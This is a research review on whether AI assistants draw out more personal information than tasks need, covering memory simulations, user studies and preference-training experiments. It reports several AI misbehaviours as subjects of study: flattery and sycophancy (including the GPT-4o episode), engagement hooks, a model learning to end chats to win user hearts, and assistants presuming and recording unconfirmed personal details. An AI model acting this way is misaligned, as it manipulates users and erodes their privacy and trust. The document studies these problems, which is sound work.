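Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used more natural prompts and newer models in *EUDAIMONIA*. They started with opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, and kept or rewrote those likely to trigger one of nine unwanted behaviours. Four concern passing as human: imitating human speech, using "we" to mean humans, failing to disclose being an AI, and inventing a personal history. The others are expressing emotions, deferring to mistaken users, flattering users, offering to replace human relationships, and using "engagement hooks" to keep users talking.

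The resulting test set has 969 messages and 3,147 checks, each for whether a model's reply shows a particular behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models without a system prompt, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8% of checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 19.2%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 28.6%. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers selected messages on which older models had already failed.

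Engagement hooks are the closest of the nine categories to over-collection. The judge's instructions list eight examples, including cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence, invitations to return and more warmth than the request called for, but none is a request for personal information. A judge might still count an intrusive question as a tactic for extending the conversation, but the score would not distinguish it from a cliffhanger. The category is also hard to score consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators on 82.5% of comparisons, but GPT-5.4, which the researchers tried as an alternative judge, agreed on only 57.5%. In a separate check, slightly rewording the user's message changed the verdict in 14 of 36 cases.

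EUDAIMONIA does measure some behaviour that could indirectly encourage disclosure. A chatbot that invents a personal history or claims to have feelings may prompt users to open up in return, as self-disclosing chatbots did in Lee's experiment. But Huang and colleagues scored only the chatbots' replies, so their results don't show whether users revealed more. They also selected casual conversations, with very few of the legal or financial questions that give an assistant the most reason to ask for sensitive details.

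### How people react to intrusive questions

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) treat privacy as a separate category of dark pattern. They divide it into "unprompted intimacy probing", in which a chatbot raises personal topics that the user didn't bring up, and "behavioral profiling", in which it infers the user's beliefs or preferences over a long conversation. They put excessive follow-up questions in a different category, "interaction padding", along with overlong answers, which essentially separates over-collecting from prolonging a chat.

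The researchers reviewed 482 reported incidents involving chatbots or language models to develop their categories. Some were posts about assistants that suddenly started asking personal questions, such as about the user's name, relationships or mental health. The posts suggest that assistants do ask such questions, but they can't show how often, because people report the conversations that bother them.

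Shi and colleagues then interviewed 34 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 29. Each participant read eleven scenarios. Every scenario showed two possible replies to the same message, only one of which contained a dark pattern. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative, without saying that one was meant to be.

Many participants found the sudden personal questions unsettling. One said the chatbot was "snooping" on their privacy. In the profiling scenario, where the assistant inferred personal details from earlier parts of the conversation, several said it had crossed a line, and one objected to it "knowing too much detail". Past experience made some people more alert. One remembered a chatbot that had unexpectedly asked about their boss during a conversation about careers.

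Only 19 of the 34 participants noticed the interaction padding. But the scenario was a long-winded explanation of a simple coding bug, so it doesn't show whether people notice excessive follow-up questions. More generally, participants tended to overlook anything that resembled a chatbot's normal helpfulness.

People are probably less guarded in practice than these reactions suggest. The participants read someone else's conversation, with an unobtrusive reply alongside for comparison. People in Zhan and colleagues' trial had their own conversations, and they answered most of the personal questions from the chatbots that helped before asking. The intimate questions in Shi's scenario were also abrupt, which probably made them easier to notice than the reciprocal chatbots' follow-up questions.

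### Perhaps users just leave things out

Incomplete requests are an innocent explanation for many personal questions. Someone who types "tax return" has not said which country they live in or what they want to know. An assistant that asks for these details may be trying to find out what would help.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which compared an ordinary assistant with one designed to seek context, lends this some support. Users of the context-seeking assistant were much more likely to reply with clarifying details. One person who had asked about a rash added that it itched painfully, which is clearly relevant. Users of the ordinary assistant more often volunteered something it hadn't asked about, changed the subject or left early.

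But a willingness to answer doesn't prove that the question was necessary. Another user asked how often to work out and told the assistant that they enjoyed walking. That detail might make the advice more appealing, but it probably wouldn't change how often they should exercise, so it is optional by the definition used here.

We can tell the two explanations apart by giving the assistant everything the task needs in the first message. If it asks only because information is missing, its personal questions should nearly disappear. If it keeps asking, and its advice is the same whatever the user answers, it is over-collecting. When a user declines to answer, the assistant can still help by answering in general terms or explaining what depends on the missing fact, so repeated requests for an optional detail would be hard to justify.

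Escher and colleagues' legal audit already contains part of such a test. They stated the user's location in only half of their conversations. When the location was included, 21 of the 23 models gave legal advice more often, and the median change across all 23 was an increase of 4.4 percentage points. They did not report whether the models also asked fewer questions. Counting the questions in those conversations would show whether assistants at least stop asking where users live once they have been told.

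## Does remembering a user draw out further details?

In simulations in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), users disclosed more to assistants that remembered earlier conversations, even though those assistants already had many of the answers they needed and asked less. The assistants took stored details for granted, and users often confirmed them or added to them. Tests with real people have given more mixed results.

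### Eighty sessions with each user

Kaneko and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, play 300 simulated users. Each user had a profile of 24 attributes, including age, occupation, income, marital status, citizenship, disability and health insurance, copied from one respondent's answers to the US Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey. Each user brought 80 everyday requests to an assistant, one per session, on matters such as work, money or travel. A session ended when the user was satisfied or after ten exchanges.

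Four models took turns as the assistant. Two were commercial (GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna) and two were open-weight, so anyone can download them (DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). They were instructed to be helpful and concise and to ask for clarification when they needed it. The instructions didn't mention gathering personal information, so the study tests default behaviour.

After each session, the assistant's model summarized what the user had said and added the summary to a file. In the memory runs, the assistant read the whole file before each new session. In the no-memory runs, it never read the file, though summaries were still added. Users and requests were the same in both, so any difference between the two files comes from how memory changed the conversations.

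### What the file gave away

After every fifth session, the assistant's model read the whole file and guessed all 24 attributes from lists of possible values. *Leakage* is the share it got right:

$$\text{Leak}_c(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{a} w_a\,\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}^{\,c}_{p,s,a}=y_{p,a}\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $c$ is the condition (such as memory or no memory), and $s$ is the session. The bracket is 1 if the guess $\hat{y}$ for user $p$ and attribute $a$ matches the true value $y$, and 0 if it is wrong or the model outputs "undetermined". The weights $w_a$ add up to one and are smaller for overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income, so that one revealing detail doesn't count twice.

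| Assistant | Leakage with memory | Leakage without memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |

These are the figures after the last session. The average gap is six percentage points, or about one and a half extra attributes per user if all 24 had equal weight. A model can get many attributes right by choosing the most common value (most people have health insurance, for example), so the high figures without memory don't mean that users revealed half of their profiles. The difference between the columns is more informative.

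The gap took time to appear. Sessions with memory were shorter and users wrote less in them, so at first the file could reveal less than it did without memory. With Qwen, this lasted for up to about half of the 80 sessions. An experiment with only a few sessions could easily miss the effect.

### How a hint becomes a fact

In one example from the simulations, a user mentions changing shifts. The summary stores this, which narrows down the user's occupation without naming it. In a later session, the assistant assumes in its reply that the user does shift work. The user goes along with this and adds a new detail, which the next summary also stores, giving the assistant more to base its next assumption on.

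This loop can continue without the user confirming anything. When an assistant with memory stated, assumed or asked to confirm a personal detail, users affirmed it 28% of the time, corrected it 5% of the time, declined to discuss it 1% of the time and let it pass the other 66%. The model sometimes recorded these unchallenged details as facts in its summaries, although it was instructed to record only what the user had said. This happened for about 2% of attributes per summary, or roughly one attribute in every two summaries. The file can therefore reveal more about the user even when they have said nothing new.

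Kaneko and colleagues compared the conversations in the second half of the runs:

| Measure | Memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|
| User messages after the first that give an attribute's actual value | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Replies that bring up a value known only from an earlier session | 38.1% | 0% (by design) |
| Replies that ask an open question about an attribute | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| Replies that assume or state a value with no basis | 7.1% | 10.9% |

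Disclosure rose while questioning fell, so a count of open questions would have made the assistants with memory look less intrusive.

The assistant's replies seem to cause the difference. Users disclosed at almost the same rate in both conditions during the first session, when the memory was still empty, and in their opening messages in later sessions, which they wrote before the assistant replied.

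The researchers also had another model delete only the mentions of personal attributes from individual replies, then generated the user's next message again. Users stated or confirmed an attribute in 20.3% of messages after the original replies, 16.8% after the edited replies, and 15.9% after replies the assistant wrote without memory. The mentions therefore account for most of memory's effect on the next message.

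Memory mostly led users to specify things they had already hinted at, rather than to raise new subjects. It roughly doubled the rate at which they first gave these specifics, from 0.7 to 1.5 times per 100 messages. The rate for attributes they had never hinted at was about the same with and without memory.

### Testing whether the loop feeds itself

A mention might affect only the user's next message, or it might also lead to more mentions later, because the user's answer goes into the file. To find out which, Kaneko and colleagues continued the memory runs for ten sessions from session 40 and edited every reply. They randomly sorted each user's attributes into three groups. They removed all mentions of attributes in the first group, removed only direct statements and requests for confirmation about those in the second, and left mentions of the third unchanged.

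Users gave the value of 58 in every 1,000 untouched attributes for the first time. With all mentions removed, they gave 37, a reduction of 21. If each mention had affected only the next message, the reduction would have been about 9, so the actual reduction was 2.3 times the predicted one. Over the first five sessions the ratio was 1.6, so the excess grew with time, as expected if each pass through the loop makes the next more likely. Removing only the direct statements and requests reduced disclosure by 1.6 times the predicted amount.

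This is the study's best causal evidence, because the attributes to edit were chosen at random and each user served as their own comparison. But human checkers judged that only 88% of sampled edits had removed every targeted mention and left the rest of the reply intact.

### Correcting and declining

About 3% of replies with memory carried forward a wrong value. To correct the record, users usually have to disclose the right value. The simulated users corrected 31% of these errors. When they neither corrected an error nor declined to discuss it, the summary stored it 65% of the time, and the model repeated it in its next set of guesses 46% of the time.

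Declining to discuss an attribute can also reveal information about it. The researchers examined this in separate runs where they instructed users not to state any of their attributes and blocked messages that did. When health insurance came up, uninsured users declined to discuss it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for insured users. After a user declined, the model's next guess was more often right for uninsured users (41%, compared with 27% otherwise) and more often wrong for insured users (accuracy fell from 90% to 71%). Citizenship, disability, unemployment and low income showed the same pattern.

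These comparisons show only associations, because the users chose when to decline. Claude's judgement also shaped what they treated as sensitive, and real people may not share it.

Kaneko and colleagues' conclusion that users cannot leave the loop on their own is too strong for products with memory controls, since their simulated users could only talk to the assistant. ChatGPT, for example, offers a "temporary chat" that it doesn't remember afterwards, as Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) point out in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. But users may not think to use such a control if they don't notice what the assistant is assuming.

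### Changing the reply or censoring the user

Kaneko and colleagues then compared ways to weaken the loop. Two filters blocked certain messages and made users write new ones. The direct filter blocked messages that stated or confirmed an attribute, and the strict filter also blocked any that narrowed one down. Both are stricter than a real product could manage, and the strict filter had access to the user's true profile. Anonymization instead rewrote either each user message or each summary before storage to remove revealing details.

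The last remedy was a short instruction to the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of the 24 attributes unless the user raised that attribute in the current conversation. The assistant could still use what the user had asked for, tried or preferred in earlier sessions.

Claude rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence with what the user had said in earlier sessions. The figures below are averages for Qwen and DeepSeek.

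| Condition | Leakage | Replies mentioning an attribute | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 31% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 54% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, instruction | 53% | 12% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Memory, direct filter | 53% | 44% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Memory, strict filter | 47% | 32% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Memory, anonymized messages | 49% | 35% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, anonymized summaries | 51% | 39% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

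The instruction brought leakage down to the no-memory level while keeping all of the gain in helpfulness and most of the gain in coherence. The strict filter and both kinds of anonymization reduced leakage further but lost most or all of the gain in coherence. A developer who cared only about privacy might still prefer them. The instruction is much easier to adopt than training-time remedies because it works on a finished model without changing it.

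The result also bears on whether the assistants were over-collecting. Helpfulness didn't fall when the assistant stopped bringing up most of the details that users had given, which suggests that the tasks seldom needed them. But the study didn't directly assess whether each request needed those details, and its scoring weakens the inference. Claude rated helpfulness from the current session alone and was told to ignore how well a reply suited circumstances that the user had not stated there. If memory led the assistant to suggest something affordable to a user on a low income, the reply would have earned no credit for it.

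The instruction also named the same 24 attributes that the leakage measure covers. It may be less effective for information outside the list, such as a diagnosis or a family quarrel.

Showing the assistant less of the file also narrowed the gap in leakage. In further runs with a different model playing the users, the gap was 8 to 11 points when the assistant read every summary and 3 to 6 points when it saw only the five summaries most relevant to the user's latest message.

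A separate benchmark, *OP-Bench* (2026), fits this result. It tests whether assistants overuse what they remember, for instance by raising irrelevant facts or repeating themselves. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%, and simple retrieval generally lowered them less than more elaborate systems did. The benchmark doesn't measure whether users disclose more in response.

### Do real people respond the same way?

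Kaneko and colleagues ran a pilot in which eight people each held 30 sessions about matters in their own lives. The assistant's memory was switched on or off every five sessions. The researchers tracked eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and told participants not to state any of them directly. By the end, the model had still guessed three to six of them correctly for each person. For every participant, more attributes were first guessed correctly with memory on than with it off, with totals of 31 and 7. Participants also left 80% of the assistant's mentions uncorrected. The pilot suggests a direction, but it is too small to estimate the size of the effect.

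A much larger trial found a weaker effect. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, randomly assigned people to chatbots with or without memory and analysed the 992 who completed five daily conversations about relationships. People with the memory chatbot did not report disclosing more. The number of disclosures they actually made rose slightly faster from day to day, but the difference between the two groups' averages narrowly missed statistical significance (3.34 against 3.04, p = 0.052). The increase was greater for opinions and personal experiences than for factual information, the category closest to Kaneko's attributes.

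The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Five sessions may be too few to show the gap, which grew slowly in the simulations. The chatbot with memory also had instructions to personalize its replies, so this trial doesn't cleanly test default behaviour.

Feeling remembered may make people more willing to talk. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) followed 24 students through ten short conversations with a voice assistant that had memory. When students felt better remembered in one session, they tended to be more comfortable sharing personal matters in the next. One student stopped trying to build a relationship after the assistant forgot their cat's name, and treated the sessions as speaking practice instead. The study had no comparison group without memory, and it measured comfort rather than what students disclosed.

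Other experiments found that memory can make people less comfortable or less willing to share. Cox and colleagues had 127 people talk to a chatbot that introduced itself either as a companion who would remember them or as a stranger who would not. When it asked about loneliness in the first session, people were less comfortable confiding in the companion than in the stranger. When it asked about hobbies first, comfort did not differ significantly. *The Impact of Memorization Capability on User's Privacy Disclosure Behavior* (Yang, 2025), a study of 84 people, found that memory made users of a health chatbot less willing to share private data, mainly because they saw more risk in doing so.

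The difference may lie in how obvious the memory is. *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023), a three-week study of 169 people, found that a chatbot raised privacy concerns when it quoted users' earlier statements word for word. A presupposition is easier to miss than a quotation. It also differs from reciprocal disclosure because the assistant returns only information it already has about the user. None of these experiments compared stating a memory openly with presupposing it, so this explanation remains untested.

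### Memory without a training test

In the simulations, four models drew out further details by default once they had a memory to read. The simulations don't show that training for helpfulness caused this, because all four models were finished products and Kaneko and colleagues did not compare any of them with an earlier version of itself.

Claude scored the replies with memory well above those without it. If human raters share that preference, training on their choices could make replies that take personal facts for granted more common.

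## Does training on people's approval teach a model to ask for more?

Training on people's approval tends to make a model ask fewer questions when each reply is scored separately, but it can make the model ask more when the score depends on how the conversation goes after a question. Neither result shows whether this training teaches a model to ask for more personal data than a task needs, because no published experiment appears to have counted a model's requests for personal data before and after RLHF. Existing studies count questions of every kind or measure how people feel after answering some.

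### What the hypothesis claims

People give higher ratings to replies that fit their circumstances, and an assistant needs personal information to write such replies. If collecting more information than the task needs never lowers the training score, training should favour any behaviour that gets the information, whether the assistant asks a question, presupposes an answer or searches the user's files.

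Some developers deliberately reward models for tailoring themselves to users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a line of research that uses information about users in the reward to fit a model to each person's preferences.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and the reward model learned from their choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$, where the context $x$ contains the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation so far. The formula includes no penalty for personal information the assistant obtained.

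If a reply that uses the user's income scores 0.2 points above a general one, the formula predicts that people will pick it about 55% of the time. A 0.2-point lead gives the same prediction whether the user volunteered the income, the assistant asked for it, or the assistant asked for it along with ten details it never used.

Privacy concerns can still affect the ratings, because annotators may mark down a question they find nosy. The people Shi and colleagues interviewed disliked abrupt personal questions even in someone else's conversation. But an annotator who approves a question about income doesn't have to reveal their own, and a well-timed question may not seem intrusive.

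Meta also filtered identifying details out of users' conversations before annotating or training on them. This filtering protects the people whose chats Meta reuses, but it doesn't lower the score of a reply that asked for those details.

### Scoring one reply at a time

Whether training on people's approval teaches a model to ask for more depends partly on when the model is scored. A clarifying question is usually useful because the user's answer improves the reply that follows. In Meta's reinforcement learning, each example was a fixed conversation history and the model was scored only on its next reply, so a question was scored on how useful it seemed by itself. If the user answered, their details could become part of the history in a later example, where the model could score well by using them. This kind of training rewards a model for using personal information well, but not for having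 asked the question that obtained it.

*STaR-GATE* (2024), which teaches models to ask clarifying questions, also describes the main preference-training methods as focused on single replies. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that this focus biases annotators. An annotator who can't see where a question would lead may prefer a complete answer, even one that guesses what the user meant.

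Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found a bias against questions in UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose preferences come from an AI model rather than people. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones.

They also tested the effect of training on those preferences. They trained a small Mistral model on sample conversations and then on UltraFeedback, saving ten versions during the second stage. Each version took the helper's part in real emotional-support conversations. The longer the preference training went on, the less closely the timing of the model's follow-up and clarifying questions matched that of the human helpers. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of its messages to 16%, compared with 28% for the humans. Clarifying questions stayed below 1% throughout.

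Shaikh and colleagues then examined Llama models that other researchers had trained on human ratings. Two methods of preference training reduced "grounding acts", which help people establish that they understand each other, by 7.0% and 12.1% on average. Grounding acts include remarks such as "I see" as well as questions, so these figures don't measure questions alone. All of these models are several generations old.

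Real users' reactions can show the same bias. Nie and colleagues found that users often don't give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying reply, but give it to the final, concrete answer instead. As a result, Meta's model for predicting thumbs-ups favoured verbose replies over clarifying questions.

Another of Meta's signals might instead reward questions. It predicted whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, and asking a question is an obvious way to get one. Nie and colleagues don't report whether replies with questions scored higher on it. They tracked a dozen features of replies across 15 versions, including length, emojis and preachy tone, but not requests for personal details.

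Meta decided against using either signal directly in reinforcement learning, partly because of such biases and partly because of an earlier failure. A reward model had rated the twelfth version of Meta's model above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but one of Meta's two measures of user engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta instead used the signals to help rank candidate replies, then trained the model on the best ones. This can still pass on the biases, though probably in weaker form.

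### Training on hearts halved the follow-up questions

A second study from Meta used user feedback directly. People who chat with Meta AI can leave a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that combined predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. Only the weight on predicted hearts differed between versions. They randomly assigned users to the three versions.

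| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% | About half |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% | About half |

After the training, users left more hearts. But people tend to leave a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model learned to end conversations. In one example, a user greeted the model partway through a chat, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

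Another example comes closer to over-collection. A user said that their day was going badly, and two versions of the model offered to talk about it. The baseline's reply ended with "What's on your mind?", while the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart ended with a list of support services. Han and colleagues attribute the higher score partly to the lack of a follow-up question.

The three versions differed only in the reward, so this is unusually good evidence that training on approval changed the model's questioning. The change goes against the simple hypothesis. However, Han and colleagues counted only questions at the end of a reply, such as "How can I help you further?" Many of these only prolong a chat, and the count would miss a question about the user's income in the middle of a reply.

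The hearts made the model's tone warmer, which may also have encouraged disclosure. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people have a lot to confide. Han and colleagues did not measure what users revealed.

### Fewer questions can still mean more data

A model that asks half as many questions might still collect more personal information if the remaining questions are about health or money. It might also make assumptions instead of asking. Shaikh and colleagues say that preference training pushes models towards assuming shared understanding, and Zhang, Knox and Choi note that models often answer an ambiguous request by assuming one meaning.

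When the missing fact is personal, that habit is presupposition, as this report uses the term. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, users disclosed more to assistants with memory, even though those assistants asked fewer open questions. Approval training could therefore reduce questioning while increasing over-collection. This is a conjecture, because nobody appears to have measured presuppositions of personal facts before and after preference training either.

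An increase in personal questions after RLHF would not by itself show that the ratings caused it. In a *CharacterFlywheel* experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that it could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the model copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations. Personal questions in those conversations could spread in the same way, even if no one preferred them.

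### Rating a question by where it leads

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from work that tries to correct the bias against questions. Zhang and colleagues rate a question by the answer it eventually produces. They used factual questions for which human annotators had supplied one or more acceptable answers, often because the wording was ambiguous. Each answer stands for a simulated user who wants that answer. When the assistant proposes a clarifying question, a second model writes each user's response, and the assistant then gives each user a final answer. With $k$ users, the question's score is

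$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i=y_i\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ wants and $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer they get. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An immediate answer gets the same kind of score, based on how many users it suits. If a question and an immediate answer tie, the immediate answer wins, which discourages unnecessary questions. The assistant then trains on the winners and losers.

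Suppose three people have each waited two weeks for a refund, see nothing on the tracker, and ask whether it is late. The wait is normal for the two who filed on paper, but not for the one who filed electronically.

| Assistant's first reply | Users who end up with the right answer |
|---|---|
| "Two weeks is normal." | 2 of 3 |
| "What is your filing status?" | 2 of 3 |
| "Did you file on paper or online?" | 3 of 3 |
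| "Did you file on paper or online, and what do you need the money for?" | 3 of 3 |

The tie rule eliminates the question about filing status, which does no better than answering at once. But both questions about how the user filed get full marks, although one also asks for something irrelevant. The rule penalizes the extra turn but not the information requested in it. Any improvement in accuracy is also enough to break a tie, so a very sensitive question could win even if it helped only one user in a hundred.

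Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three small language models. They measured accuracy with F1, a score that rises when a system gives the answers users want and falls when it gives wrong ones.

| Base model | F1, always answers at once | F1, questions trained on single-reply ratings | F1, questions trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.4 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
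| Gemma | 21.4 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The systems in the last two columns always asked a question first. Zhang and colleagues also trained assistants that could choose between asking and answering. After training on outcomes, the share of cases in which the assistant asked a question rose from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3, and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. Training that credits a question with its later benefit can therefore make a model ask more, even when ties go to the immediate answer.

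The Llama 2 assistant's extra questions were poorly targeted at ambiguity. Its choices of when to ask matched human judgements of which requests were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. Zhang and colleagues found that clarifying questions also helped models answer requests that people considered clear, which may partly explain this.

These results don't show over-collection, because a user who explains which kind of football they mean reveals very little. The simulated users also had no privacy to lose and no reason to find a question tiresome, so the experiment left out most of the reasons a real person might rate a question poorly.

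Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't ensure better ones, either. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, follow-ups rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, one and a half times the human helpers' rate. But the model still seldom asked them where a human would have. The researchers warn that numerous questions could lead people to disclose sensitive information, and they call limiting questions to relevant information an open challenge.

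### People who answer questions are happier and check less

Zhang and colleagues' method rewards a question only if the final answer is right. People may rate a model's questions well even when its answer is wrong. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. In each task, half answered two clarifying questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation, and the other half got one straight away. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement stated in the task.

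| Measure | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 52% | 39% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, though their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. They were also more likely to accept a mistake about a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than a mistake about another part (43%). For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wants to install a smart lock themselves, then recommend one that suits self-installation but arrives a week after the deadline. Because the recommendation reflects what the user just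 said, it may seem settled.

If developers trained a model on users' satisfaction or acceptance at the end of such a conversation, they could reward its questions even when the recommendation was wrong. This evidence supports the hypothesis more directly than Zhang and colleagues' results, because the approval came from people. It also suggests that approval can overstate how much the information helped.

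This evidence is limited in several ways. The difference in satisfaction only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), and ratings of how useful the recommendations were did not differ significantly. The group without questions got options that the researchers had chosen at random, so their recommendations suited them less well. Zheng and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a more personal reply. This matters less for the hypothesis, because either effect would raise the reward. A bigger limitation is that the questions were about preferences such as self-installation, and most participants found them relevant and easy to answer. People might be much less satisfied after questions about their health or debts.

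### How far the comparison with sycophancy goes

Sycophancy is the best-documented failure of approval training, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a natural comparison. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' clicks can favour agreeable replies, so using them as a reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

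Relying on momentary approval could also teach a model to ask for more personal data than it needs. A user who enjoys a well-tailored reply may click thumbs-up long before finding out where their details went, just as a flattered user may click before acting on bad advice. OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy, and the company released the model although some of its expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. A developer that doesn't count unnecessary requests for personal data could likewise release a model that makes them without noticing the problem.

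The analogy also fails in other ways. Agreement pleases people immediately, and an assistant can praise a business plan without knowing anything about who wrote it. A question delays the reward and may annoy the user. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give thumbs-ups at the end of conversations, where flattery is common, and withhold them from replies that ask for clarification. Training on those ratings would therefore teach a model to flatter more and ask fewer questions.

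Personal information can still make flattery more effective, because an assistant that remembers a user's ambitions and grievances has more to agree with. OpenAI reported that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's remedies might also affect the two problems differently. After the episode, it said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight and introduce more personalization features. Rewarding long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people later regret. But it could also reward an assistant for obtaining a detail in the first week and using it to improve replies for months, which scoring single replies does not do.

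## What happens when models are rewarded for learning about the user?

Models that are rewarded for learning about the user ask more questions, sometimes even when the request was already clear. They may also collect personal details that the task doesn't need, depending on what kind of information they are rewarded for learning. The researchers who designed these rewards mostly wanted better answers. They tested their methods on simulated users, so their experiments don't show how much unnecessary information these models would collect from real people.

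### A bonus for knowing the user

A curiosity reward directly rewards a model for learning about the user, whereas single-reply ratings and thumbs-up clicks reward personal information only when it makes a reply more pleasing. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added one to multi-turn RLHF because most ways of personalizing an assistant rely on a long history with the user, which new users don't have.

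Their assistant keeps a running estimate of which type of user it is talking to. In its simplest form, the bonus for improving that estimate in turn $t$ is

$$r^{\text{cur}}_t=b_t(u^*)-b_{t-1}(u^*),$$

where $u^*$ is the user's true type and $b_t(u^*)$ is the probability that the estimate gives to that type after turn $t$. Suppose an automated tutor has no idea at first whether a student prefers worked examples or discussion, so each has a probability of 0.5. If one question raises the probability of the right type to 0.9, that question earns 0.4.

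Wan and colleagues used two simulated settings. In Education Dialogue, a teacher talks to a student, and in Exercise Recommendation, the assistant suggests a form of exercise. The ordinary reward arrives only at the end of a conversation, so it is hard to tell during training which message led to it. The bonus arrives in the turn that improved the estimate, so an opening question about the user can be rewarded immediately. Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later rewards a little, which favours asking early.

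Without discounting, the bonuses over a conversation of $T$ turns add up to $b_T(u^*)-b_0(u^*)$, which can't exceed 1. Once the tutor is 90% sure of the student's type, further questions can earn at most 0.1 in total. This limits the model's incentive to keep asking, as long as the developer has defined only a few types. If the "type" were a full profile, like the 24 census attributes in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, the assistant could keep earning bonuses until it knew them all.

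A model earns no bonus for learning an attribute unrelated to the user's type, because the attribute doesn't change its estimate of that type. But a detail the task doesn't require can still help predict the type. For example, marital status doesn't affect which exercise suits a person's knees. If married users in the training conversations happened to prefer home workouts, however, asking about marriage would earn a bonus. Asking whether the user wants to exercise at home would also earn one, and the formula doesn't favor either question.

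An assistant can also earn the bonus without asking anything, by inferring a user's type from how they write. Calculating the bonus requires the user's true type, which only a simulation can reliably supply. With real users, a developer might have to reward the assistant's certainty instead, which can rise even when its guess is wrong.

### Paying for items on a checklist

A narrower approach is to list the missing facts in advance and reward the model for asking about those. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) does this with AskBench, a benchmark built from exam-style questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. A language model removes important details from each question and lists what it removed. The assistant sees only the incomplete question. Another model plays the user, reveals a detail only if the assistant asks for it, and judges the assistant's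 messages.

In one example, the original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for a diagnosis based on his electrocardiogram (ECG). In the incomplete version, the only detail is that a patient has chest pain. The checklist includes the patient's age and medical history, whether the pain is acute, and the ECG pattern.

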